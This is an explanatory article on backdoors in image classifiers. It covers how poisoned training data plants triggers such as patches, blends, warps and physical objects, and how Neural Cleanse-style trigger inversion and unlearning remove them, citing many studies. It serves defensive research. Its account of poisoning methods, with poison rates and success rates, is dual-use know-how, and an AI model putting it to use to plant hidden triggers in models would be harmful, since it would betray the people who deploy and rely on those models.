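# Realistic Trigger Masks for Removing Backdoors from Image Models

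## What are backdoors, triggers and trigger masks?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that a particular trigger in the picture activates. The model labels images without the trigger about as well as any other model, but when the trigger is present it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. For example, a small sticker can make a road-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. The trigger can be a block of edited pixels, a faint overlay, a pair of sunglasses or almost anything else that a model can learn to recognise.

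Some methods remove a backdoor from a trained model by imitating the attacker's trigger. The defender makes an artificial trigger, adds it to clean pictures and retrains the model to label them correctly. The artificial trigger consists of two arrays of numbers, a mask that sets how far the trigger replaces each pixel and a pattern that holds the replacement colours. A single mask and pattern can describe some attackers' triggers exactly but others hardly at all, which causes much of the difficulty in this kind of repair.

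### Poisoned training data

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions match the labels in a large set of examples. Anyone who controls some of those examples can therefore influence what the model learns. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used this influence in one of the earliest backdoor attacks. The attacker picks training images at random, adds the trigger to copies of them, and gives each copy the label that the trigger is meant to produce. Ordinary training on the original and altered images then teaches the model to predict that label when the trigger is present.

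The standard trigger for this attack is a white square in a corner of the image. Gu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits used a single bright pixel or a small group of them at the bottom right, where they had checked that clean digits are always dark. In *Neural Cleanse*, an early and influential defence, Wang, Yao and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a white 4×4-pixel square on 32×32 images of German traffic signs. They chose a target label at random and poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, depending on the test. The backdoored classifier assigned the attacker's label to 97.40% of test images with the square. It still classified 96.51% of clean signs correctly, against 96.83% for a model trained the same way on clean data.

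The training objective explains why the square takes hold. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write it as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a penalty for wrong answers:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

θ is the model's weights, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are clean images with their true labels, the x′ⱼ are poisoned images, and yₜ is the attacker's label. Training reduces both sums in the same way. The poisoned images show many different signs under one label, but they all contain the square, so relying on the square is the easy way to reduce the second sum. The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean images.

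Gu and colleagues pictured a backdoored model as two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Since the customer usually fixes the model's architecture, the attacker has to find weights that make a single network do both. In their digit models, some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger. One version of the attack trained the model to label each digit as the next one up whenever the trigger was present. The model mislabelled over 99% of triggered images, while its error on clean digits was slightly lower than that of a model without the backdoor. A customer who checks accuracy on held-out clean images would therefore accept it.

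Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who trains the model for someone else or uploads it to a public repository. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed an attacker with much less access, who knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few pictures to the data. With about 50 poisoned faces in a set of roughly 600,000 images, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. BadNets and this attack both rely on wrong labels, which someone checking the data carefully might notice. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) distinguishes these "dirty-label" attacks from "clean-label" ones, in which the attacker adds triggers but leaves the labels unchanged.

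Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. One backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, whereas an adversarial change is tailored to one image and generally fails on others. A backdoor also requires tampering with the model, which an adversarial example does not.

### The stamping equation

Wang and colleagues describe the act of putting a trigger on an image with one equation, which they apply to every pixel:

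x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original pixel value, Δ is the pattern's value at that position, m is the mask's value, and x′ is the result. The mask's value ranges from 0, which leaves the original pixel unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern, and values in between mix the two. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pattern is white (255) and the mask's value is 0.5, the stamped pixel is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 255 = 177.5, a grey halfway between the original and white.

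A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The pattern also has three, but the mask has only one, so the trigger is equally opaque in all three colours. For the white square on a traffic sign, the mask is 1 at 16 of the image's 1,024 pixels (1.6%) and 0 at the rest. On 224×224-pixel face images, Wang and colleagues enlarged the square to 24×24 pixels to keep it at about 1% of the image.

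The sum of the mask's values measures the trigger's size, which is 16 for the small square. An attacker who pastes a solid patch needs only zeros and ones. Fractions matter more to the defender, who searches for an unknown mask by changing its values in small steps and following the effect on the model's output. Small steps would be impossible if each value had to be either 0 or 1.

### Which triggers a fixed mask can describe

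A fixed mask and pattern reproduce a solid local patch perfectly, since the attacker used a fixed mask and pattern to make it. The patch need not be square. Chen and colleagues edited pictures of glasses onto faces and left the face visible wherever the glasses image was transparent, so the mask in the stamping equation has the shape of the glasses. With one pair of purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 90%.

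The stamping equation also describes some triggers that cover the whole image. Chen and colleagues also blended a cartoon of Hello Kitty into photographs with the formula α·k + (1 − α)·x, where k is the cartoon and α the strength of the blend. This is the stamping equation with a mask value of α at every pixel. At α = 0.2, a pixel of 100 under a white part of the cartoon becomes 131, a change that is easy to overlook. On a 32×32 image, however, the mask's values add up to 204.8, nearly thirteen times the total for the white square, so searching for small masks is the wrong way to find this trigger.

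A mask fits less closely, and can only approximate the trigger, when the attacker adds a signal to the image, such as a pattern of faint stripes. Suppose the signal raises one pixel position by 20, so that 100 becomes 120 in one photograph and 200 becomes 220 in another. No single pair of m and Δ can produce both changes, because mixing in a fixed colour always shrinks the difference between the two original values, while adding 20 to each preserves it.

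Other attackers vary the trigger from image to image. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) introduced triggers whose pattern and position both change. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a second network to produce a trigger for each image that works only on that image. The stamping equation still holds for each image, but m and Δ now change from one image to the next.

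The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a slight, smooth warp of the whole image, which moves existing pixels without adding content. The warp is the same for every image, but its effect on each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, so no fixed pattern can reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small object photographs, the backdoored model assigned the attacker's label to 99.55% of warped images and classified 94.15% of clean images correctly.

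Physical triggers are real objects that were in the scene when someone took the picture. Wenger and colleagues used everyday items that an attacker can put on, such as sunglasses, stickers and a bandana. A person could trace a good mask around the object in any one photograph, but that mask would no longer fit in the next, where the head has turned, the light has changed and hair covers part of the sunglasses.

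Semantic attributes are the triggers least like a mask, because the triggered images share a concept but the pixels that carry it differ each time. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, list green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall as examples from earlier work. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) uses software that edits a facial attribute, or redraws a photograph in an ink or cartoon style. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that the attacker has to choose an attribute that few images have, because the correct label and the attacker's label conflict on every image that has it.

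Glasses can fit several of these categories. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify them as a semantic trigger in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. They are a local patch when edited onto aligned faces, and a physical object when worn in front of a camera. In the physical attack that Chen and colleagues describe, one specific pair of reading glasses activates the backdoor, but a different pair does not. A defender who knows only that the trigger is "glasses" therefore can't tell which kind of mask to use.

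Digital attacks have also moved beyond fixed, local triggers. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2024) classifies nine prominent attacks by whether the trigger is local or global, whether it is the same for every image, and whether it replaces pixels, adds to them or warps them. Of the nine, only BadNets uses a local trigger that is the same for every image.

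### Two meanings of "natural"

The word "natural" has two different uses in this literature. In one, it describes the trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee et al., 2022) looks for ordinary objects that already appear alongside other things in public photo collections. If an attacker relabels every picture of a table with a pencil on it as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger. The attacker creates this backdoor deliberately, but without editing the images. "Natural trigger" is the clearer name for such an object.

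In its other use, "natural backdoor" means a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term this way for models trained on clean data in the standard way, and reports 315 such weaknesses in 56 downloaded models. The title of the paper on photo collections uses the same term for the planted kind, so anyone searching the literature could confuse the two. Training a new model without the mislabelled pictures would remove the pencil backdoor, but it could easily reproduce a weakness that came from clean data.

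### Measuring an attack and a repair

Three percentages describe how a backdoored or repaired model behaves.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's label.
- **Triggered accuracy** is the share of triggered test images that the model still classifies correctly. Dunnett and colleagues call it recovery accuracy.

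When calculating the attack success rate, Dunnett and colleagues exclude test images that truly belong to the attacker's label, but the formula that Abbasi and colleagues give includes them. With ten equally common labels, a model that has no backdoor and labels every image correctly would score 10% if those images are included and 0% if they are excluded.

A successful attack combines high clean accuracy with a high attack success rate. A successful repair needs more than a low attack success rate. Suppose a repaired model classifies only 2% of triggered stop signs as "speed limit". It may classify all of the other 98% correctly as "stop", or it may classify a third of them as "yield". Only triggered accuracy distinguishes these two cases, and papers do not always report it. Dunnett and colleagues make this complaint about MM-BD, a method that caps unusually large signals inside the network.

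Chen and colleagues also measure the attack success rate with a wrong key, a trigger similar to the attacker's but not the same. This rate matters for object triggers, and it should be 0% for a precise backdoor.

### What the defender has to work with

Most studies of repair make the same assumptions about the defender's resources. Wang and colleagues assume access to the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to test and modify the model. Dunnett and colleagues test repairs with small clean sets of 2, 10 and 100 images per label, or as few as 86 images for the 43 German traffic signs. The defender has no triggered images in either case.

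Discarding the model would be simpler, but the defender may have no replacement. Wang and colleagues mention users who have the infected model and some validation images but never had the original training data, so they cannot retrain from scratch.

Other assumptions lead to other methods. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, give the defender the model but no images, which is enough to look for suspicious weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, assume the defender can only query the model and see its answers, so their defence cleans incoming images and leaves the model unchanged. Berta and colleagues assume the defender has the full clean training set and the exact training recipe, which is far more than usual.

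A defender with a model and a few clean images can retrain the model, but has no example of the trigger to retrain against. The defender usually doesn't know the attacker's label either. The defender therefore has to compute or draw any trigger that goes onto the retraining images.

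## How does retraining with a synthetic mask remove a backdoor?

Retraining a model on images that carry a trigger but keep their correct labels is called unlearning. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, computes the trigger for this step from the backdoored model. It searches for the smallest trigger that makes the model predict each label, flags the labels whose triggers are abnormally small, and retrains the model with those triggers.

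### Searching for a trigger

The search, or trigger inversion, treats each label in turn as a possible target of the attack. The model's weights stay fixed. Only the mask m and the pattern Δ in the stamping equation change, and an optimiser adjusts them to solve this problem over a set of clean images:

minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped image x′, and yₜ is the label being tested. The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently predicts yₜ. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, also called its L1 norm, and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask.

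A small increase in a pixel's mask value changes the stamped pixel, and the gradient of the loss measures how that change affects the prediction. The increase also raises the penalty by λ per unit of mask. The mask therefore grows at a pixel only if the loss falls by more than λ per unit, on average over the clean images. Elsewhere it shrinks towards 0, so most of the finished mask is empty.

If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too low, the mask spreads over pixels that contribute little. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger made the model assign the chosen label to more than 99% of clean images. They found that detection did not depend much on this threshold.

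A trigger of this kind exists for every label, even in a model without a backdoor. For example, pasting a large enough stop sign over any photograph will make a road-sign classifier label it "stop". Poisoned training has already linked a 16-pixel square to the attacker's label, so a mask of about that size is enough to trigger it, while other labels usually need a larger mask.

### Flagging the attacker's label

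Neural Cleanse compares the norms of all the masks to find any that are unusually small. It scores each mask by dividing its norm's distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, which is the median of those distances. The deviation is first multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The method flags a label if its mask's norm is below the median and its score is above 2.

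Suppose a model with ten labels produces masks with norms of 15, 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66 and 70. The median is 59. The distances from it are 44, 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and their median is 5.5, or 8.15 after scaling. The smallest mask scores 44 ÷ 8.15 = 5.4, far above the threshold, while the next smallest scores only 1.1. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the smallest mask would score only about 2.6, because its extreme value distorts both.

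All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had a label that scored above 3, while no label in the matching clean models reached 2. The test wrongly flagged 23 labels in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels and one in another with 2,622. Retraining with the triggers for these labels as well lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The test relies on most labels being clean. If five of the ten masks in the example had norms from 15 to 19, and the rest had norms from 60 to 70, the median would fall between the two groups and no mask would score close to 2. Wang and colleagues saw this failure on traffic signs when they planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 labels. The search still recovered the right triggers. Even with all 43 labels backdoored, retraining with every recovered trigger cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A defender can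 therefore skip the flagging step and retrain with the triggers recovered for all labels.

The search takes the most time because it has to run once per label. Searching all 1,283 labels of the face recogniser took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 14.6 seconds per label. Stopping most searches early and completing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. A full search of the larger face models could take up to 17 days.

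### The unlearning step

Wang and colleagues took 10% of the clean training data, stamped the recovered trigger on 20% of that sample and left every label unchanged. They then retrained the model for only one epoch, a single pass through the sample. For the set of 35,288 traffic-sign images, this means about 3,529 images, 706 of them stamped. They used all the training images only for PubFig, a small set of 5,850 photographs of public figures.

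The objective closely resembles the one that created the backdoor:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yⱼ)

The stamped images x′ⱼ now have their true labels yⱼ instead of the attacker's label yₜ. During the attack, the model could easily reduce the second sum by relying on the white square. In retraining, the square appears on images labeled as stop signs, speed limits and yield signs, so it no longer helps to predict the label. A model that still responds to the square misclassifies most of the stamped images, and training changes the weights that cause this response.

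Retraining on clean images alone doesn't push a model to drop its backdoor. The images don't contain the square, so the model can classify all of them correctly and keep the backdoor.

Unlearning takes one or two orders of magnitude less computation than training the model from scratch, and the retraining determines which weights to change. Pruning, Wang and colleagues' other repair, requires the defender to choose which neurons to switch off, and it worked poorly on some of the models.

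### Results on six models

Wang and colleagues built four of the six models with the BadNets method. One classifies handwritten digits, one classifies traffic signs, and two recognise faces, one from YouTube videos and the other from PubFig. The remaining two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the developers of the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to strongly activate particular neurons and doesn't require the original training data.

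Each model was retrained in three ways: with the recovered trigger, with the attacker's true trigger, and with clean images only. The table shows the true trigger's attack success rate before and after retraining.

| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
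| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the four BadNets models, the images stamped with the recovered trigger are clearly what weakens the backdoor. Retraining on clean images barely affected it, while adding the trigger to a fifth of the images brought the attack success rate below 7%.

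The two Trojan models provide much weaker evidence that the recovered trigger helps remove a backdoor, because retraining on clean images alone removed most or all of it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's dependence on a few specific neurons, which ordinary training can easily reset. BadNets training changes weights in every layer, and its effects are harder to undo.

Retraining with an approximate trigger can work nearly as well as retraining with the true one. On digits and traffic signs, the difference was less than 0.3 percentage points. The recovered masks were smaller than the true ones, but they work for unlearning because they activate many of the same neurons. In the traffic-sign model, the neurons most involved in the backdoor had an average activation of 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered trigger and 304 with the true trigger.

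The gap was larger on faces. After retraining with the synthetic mask, 6.70% of triggered faces (about one in fifteen) still received the attacker's label, compared with none after retraining with the true trigger. An attacker who can try several photographs could still succeed at that rate.

Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs, from 96.51% to 92.91%. The stamped images were probably not the main cause, since retraining on clean images alone lowered accuracy even more, to 92.02%. Both Trojan models became more accurate, with Trojan Square rising from 70.80% to 79.20%, because retraining also repaired the damage the attack had done to their ordinary performance.

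These results don't include triggered accuracy. Wang and colleagues also retrained on part of the original training set, which many defenders would not have. The search worked about as well with half of the test set, and they report that the amount of data generally had little effect on unlearning.

All six triggers were digital. The fixed white square in the BadNets models is also close to the best case for the method, since a single mask and pattern describe it exactly.

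### Harder digital triggers

Wang and colleagues also tested several ways an attacker might evade the defence. When they gave each pixel of the square a random colour, unlearning still brought the attack success rate below 4.2% in all four BadNets models.

Large triggers interfere with the flagging step because the attacker's label needs a mask as big as those for clean labels. On traffic signs, the method could no longer pick out the attacker's label once the square trigger exceeded 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large the masks for clean labels are. On the YouTube faces, which have many more labels, the method still detected triggers covering 39% of the image.

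An attacker can also train several triggers for the same label. Wang and colleagues put nine white squares in different positions on the traffic signs, and each square activated the backdoor by itself. One round of search and retraining removed only one trigger, because the search returns a single small mask for each label. After three rounds, all nine triggers had attack success rates below 5%.

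Another variant affects only some kinds of image, such as a trigger that makes the model read stop signs as speed limits but has no effect on other signs. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), an early independent test, found that Neural Cleanse failed when the attack involved a single source label. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger that works on images of every label, and such a trigger may not exist in this case. Wang and colleagues propose searching each pair of source and target labels separately, which worked in a test on digits. For 43 traffic signs, however, this requires 1,806 searches instead of 43.

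### Evaluations since 2019

*Isolate Trigger* (2025), a defence against attacks designed to evade detection, still uses this unlearning step. It retrains the model with a recovered trigger and correct labels, and cites the residual attack success rate of under 6.70% as a reason for choosing unlearning over pruning.

Neural Cleanse as a whole has done less well in broader tests. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of different kinds of trigger, reports that the method's search takes a lot of computation and that multiple or large triggers can easily bypass it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 11,492 pairings of attacks and defences. Most defences could easily remove a BadNets backdoor, but the attack that blends a faint picture over the whole image remained difficult on all four datasets. Success against a white square is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work against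 other triggers.

As Wu and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 10%, the attack success rate left after Neural Cleanse first rose and then fell sharply. Plain fine-tuning, which is further training on clean images, followed a similar curve. They suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits its clean images less well, so retraining on them changes the weights more. The original Neural Cleanse experiments used training data that was at least 10% poisoned, which may have made those backdoors easier to remove than ones planted with fewer poisoned images. However, Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning ratio had little effect on most of the methods they tested.

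Neural Cleanse had its least encouraging result in their evaluation of 16 repairs. They ran it only on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, because it needs more computation as the number of labels grows. It left a notably higher attack success rate than Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method that removes the neurons clean images activate least and then fine-tunes the model. It also restored fewer triggered images to their correct labels, and overall it did not beat plain fine-tuning.

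It isn't clear whether this tested unlearning. Dunnett and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as pruning the model's final layer, which is different from the retraining described above. But they used the BackdoorBench software, whose developers classify their version of Neural Cleanse as fine-tuning. They also gave the defender at most 100 images per label, while a 10% sample of the CIFAR-10 training set contains about 500 per label. The result is a reason for caution about the method as people may run it in practice, but it does not overturn the original comparison between stamped and clean images.

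Trigger inversion has a stronger record in detection than in repair. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US intelligence research programme that ran competitions to find backdoors in trained models. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach there, especially as the models grew larger. But the original search did not scale well. On models that locate several objects in a picture, scanners such as Neural Cleanse averaged 50 hours per model, when the competition allowed ten minutes. A newer search method took a few hundred seconds.

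Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, since a repaired model may keep weaknesses that the defender cannot see. A low attack success rate does not rule out such weaknesses. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined models repaired by three recent methods, including one based on trigger inversion. A few epochs of further training on data with a small number of poisoned images brought the attack success rate back above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor largely resisted the same training.

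## Why does a synthetic mask differ from the attacker's trigger, and when does it matter?

Trigger inversion looks for the smallest trigger that works, but an attacker doesn't need to make the trigger that small. In all six Neural Cleanse models, the recovered mask was smaller than the true one, yet every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images.

The table compares the norms of the masks and the neurons that mattered most to each trigger. For the last column, Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of these neurons in the second-to-last layer for each trigger, then divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The score ranges from 0 for sets with no neurons in common to 1 for identical sets.

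| Model | True mask norm | Recovered mask norm | Recovered as share of true | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.892 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.583 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.117 |

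In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the attacker's white square. In the two Trojan models, it appeared somewhere else in the image and looked nothing like the original.

The PubFig mask lost 70% of its size, but its trigger and the true one relied on largely the same neurons. The overlap figures for the smaller networks are less reliable because 1% of the layer is only about five neurons for digits and traffic signs, and one or two for YouTube faces. PubFig and Trojan Square are a fairer comparison because both use the same large face-recognition architecture. The overlap was 0.775 for PubFig and 0.104 for Trojan Square.

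### The size penalty drops redundant pixels

The size penalty strips out any pixel that barely helps to produce the chosen label, even if it belongs to the attacker's trigger.

A toy example shows how this could spoil a repair. Suppose each of a trigger's 16 pixels adds 1 to a score inside the model, and the model outputs the attacker's label whenever the score reaches 6. Inversion needs only six pixels to reach that score, so it returns a six-pixel mask. If retraining makes the model ignore those six pixels and changes nothing else, the full trigger still scores 10 and the backdoor survives. The defender would not notice, because the recovered trigger now scores 0.

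With a threshold of 9, inversion has to keep nine pixels. Retraining then leaves seven, whose score of 7 is too low to activate the backdoor. In general, a trigger of n pixels with a threshold of t has n − t pixels left after retraining, so the backdoor survives if n is at least 2t. A second round of search and retraining can then remove it. With the threshold of 6, the second round would find six of the ten remaining pixels and leave only four.

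Neurons can be redundant in the same way. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues had to switch off nearly 30% to remove it, because lower-ranked neurons could still activate it.

Unlearning with the recovered PubFig mask cut the true trigger's success rate to about 6%, even though that mask had less than a third of the true mask's norm. Under the rule in the toy case, the backdoor should have survived, so retraining must have changed more than the model's response to the pixels in the mask. A likely explanation is that all the square's pixels feed into many of the same neurons, so weakening those neurons' connection to the attacker's label also disables the pixels that the mask left out. In the toy case, this would be like raising the threshold, which affects all 16 pixels at once.

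### The model may not have learned the exact trigger

Poisoned training rewards any feature that separates triggered images from clean ones, so the model doesn't need to learn the trigger's exact shape or colour. A slightly different trigger may activate the backdoor more strongly than the attacker's own. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the triggers they recovered from colour models contained many non-white pixels, although the attacker's trigger was a pure white square.

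WaNet warps the whole image in a way that no fixed mask can reproduce. Even so, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) used an improved search to find unusually small triggers for the attacker's label in the publicly available WaNet models. The models had apparently learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines, which a small trigger can imitate.

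With the new search, all four WaNet models scored between 2.25 and 3.15 on the outlier test, above the threshold of 2. With the original Neural Cleanse search, they scored between 1.03 and 1.74, so the test missed all of them. A mask can therefore reveal a backdoor even when it can't represent the trigger. These detection scores don't show whether retraining with such a mask would also stop the model responding to the warp.

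### The search can stop at a poor answer

The recovered trigger may not even be the smallest one that works. Neural Cleanse changes the mask and the pattern together, and the stamping equation multiplies one by the other. Its derivatives show why this causes trouble:

∂x′/∂Δ = m  and  ∂x′/∂m = Δ − x

Where the mask value m is close to 0, changing the pattern's colour Δ barely affects the stamped pixel, so the search gets little information about which colour works best. While the colour is poor, increasing m also brings little benefit. The search can then settle in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

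Tao and colleagues found that the resulting masks contain many faint values. In one test, they searched a normally trained CIFAR-10 model for a trigger that makes it label planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, and its trigger worked on 66% of the plane images. Many of the mask's values were below 0.1, which keeps at least 90% of the original pixel. These faint changes were still necessary, because the success rate fell quickly once fewer than about 150 pixels remained.

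Their own search gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening, with no mask. It measures the size of each change with an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero change and near the largest possible change. The search can therefore leave most pixels alone and change a few strongly. For planes and dogs, it found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83% of images.

The difference was larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. To make a normally trained model label sea turtles as kangaroos, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new turtle images. The new search changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%. Most of the Neural Cleanse triggers also stopped working after a rotation of 2° or a rescaling to 96%.

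A better search comes closer to the same goal, the smallest trigger that works, so its mask doesn't necessarily look more like the attacker's trigger. On two backdoored models with polygon-shaped triggers, the new search returned triggers of 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 for Neural Cleanse. If the attacker's trigger contains redundant pixels, a better search will discard more of them.

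Smaller triggers may still be more useful for retraining. Tao and colleagues retrained a normally trained classifier of house numbers to resist the triggers that each method found, then used Neural Cleanse to measure how large a trigger had to be to fool the retrained models. The average size rose from 55 to 123 after retraining with the smaller triggers, but only to 76 with Neural Cleanse's own. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point with the smaller triggers. The classifier had no planted backdoor, so this experiment doesn't show how well the smaller triggers would remove one.

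All these searches follow the model's gradients. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Shaping* that the searches succeed because common backdoors tolerate variations of their trigger, though a backdoor can work without this tolerance.

### Many different inputs activate one backdoor

This tolerance can extend to patches that hardly resemble the attacker's. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) backdoored a classifier with five ImageNet labels, using a 30×30-pixel patch of random colours as the trigger. They then made other patches of the same size by inspecting the model, without the original trigger or the training data. The best of these worked on 89.20% of test images, while the attacker's patch worked on 72.60%.

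Adversarial patches can fool clean models too, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers, where the resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate study, people new to backdoors used the same method to make patches, which had an average success rate of 97% on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. The poisoning had therefore made the models vulnerable to a range of patches.

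The Trojan models may be an extreme case. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Trojan Attack disturbs more neurons than the few it targets, and so creates a wider range of working triggers. The search returns the smallest of them, which would explain why the trigger it found had so little in common with the attacker's.

### The search can find a natural backdoor

Some triggers that inversion finds have nothing to do with an attacker. Tao, Shen and colleagues give the example of a clean set of face photographs in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A model trained on them may learn to identify the person by the glasses, which then act as a trigger when anyone else wears them. Trigger inversion searches only for small triggers that produce a label, so it can't distinguish this natural backdoor from a planted one.

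Natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao and colleagues found a trigger of about 22×22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, for a normally trained ImageNet model, while the planted patch they compared it with covered about 48×48 pixels. The natural trigger changed the model's answer to a single chosen label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. All 56 downloaded models they examined had at least one natural backdoor. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best natural patch triggers had an average success rate of 88.31%.

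These weaknesses come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues computed triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the triggers still worked on more than 70% of images. The researchers suspect the models had learned similar superficial features from the same photographs.

If an attacker plants a large patch for a label that already has a small natural trigger, the size penalty favours the natural trigger. The defender may then retrain the model against that trigger and leave the planted backdoor in place. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) encountered a natural trigger while working with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. In one case, the patch they recovered from a backdoored model also fooled the clean version.

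Retraining against one kind of natural trigger protects only partly against others. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model with patch triggers that they kept recomputing during training. The success rate fell from 94.99% to 26.93% for new patch triggers, from 75.36% to 11.48% for triggers whose position and pattern vary between images, and only from 47.56% to 35.93% for triggers that resemble a photo filter. Triggers that replace half of the picture with part of another image still worked every time, which is expected given how much of the picture they change. A synthetic mask therefore has to be at least similar in kind to the attacker's trigger.

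### When the mismatch defeats a repair

Pruning depends heavily on how well the recovered trigger matches the attacker's, because the recovered trigger determines which neurons are removed. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they reacted to the recovered trigger, and switched them off in that order. In the traffic-sign model, where the neuron overlap was 0.892, removing 30% of the neurons cut the success rate of both triggers to nearly zero. In Trojan Square, where the overlap was 0.104, the same amount of pruning cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the attacker's at 87.3%. A defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had largely worked.

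A filter that blocks suspicious images has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues built one that rejects any image that strongly activates the neurons linked to the recovered trigger. When they set it to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in the BadNets models, but 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other.

Unlearning appears to tolerate a poor match much better. With the same recovered trigger, it removed most of the Trojan Square backdoor, but so did retraining on clean images alone. PubFig is better evidence, because retraining on clean images barely weakened its backdoor. Unlearning worked there with a mask that was much too small but was in the right place and activated mostly the right neurons. None of the six models had both a poorly matched mask and a backdoor that could withstand clean retraining, so the results don't show whether unlearning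 would work in that case.

Abdelraheem and colleagues offer some evidence from larger models that an imperfect trigger can be good enough to locate a backdoor in the weights. They first train the backdoored model a little further on triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor. They then subtract the resulting change from the original weights. With the true trigger, this reduced attack success rates from over 90% to below 2% for patches, overlays and warps. With recovered triggers, the method still removed backdoors more effectively than the defences they compared it with, and it kept over 90% of the model's clean accuracy.

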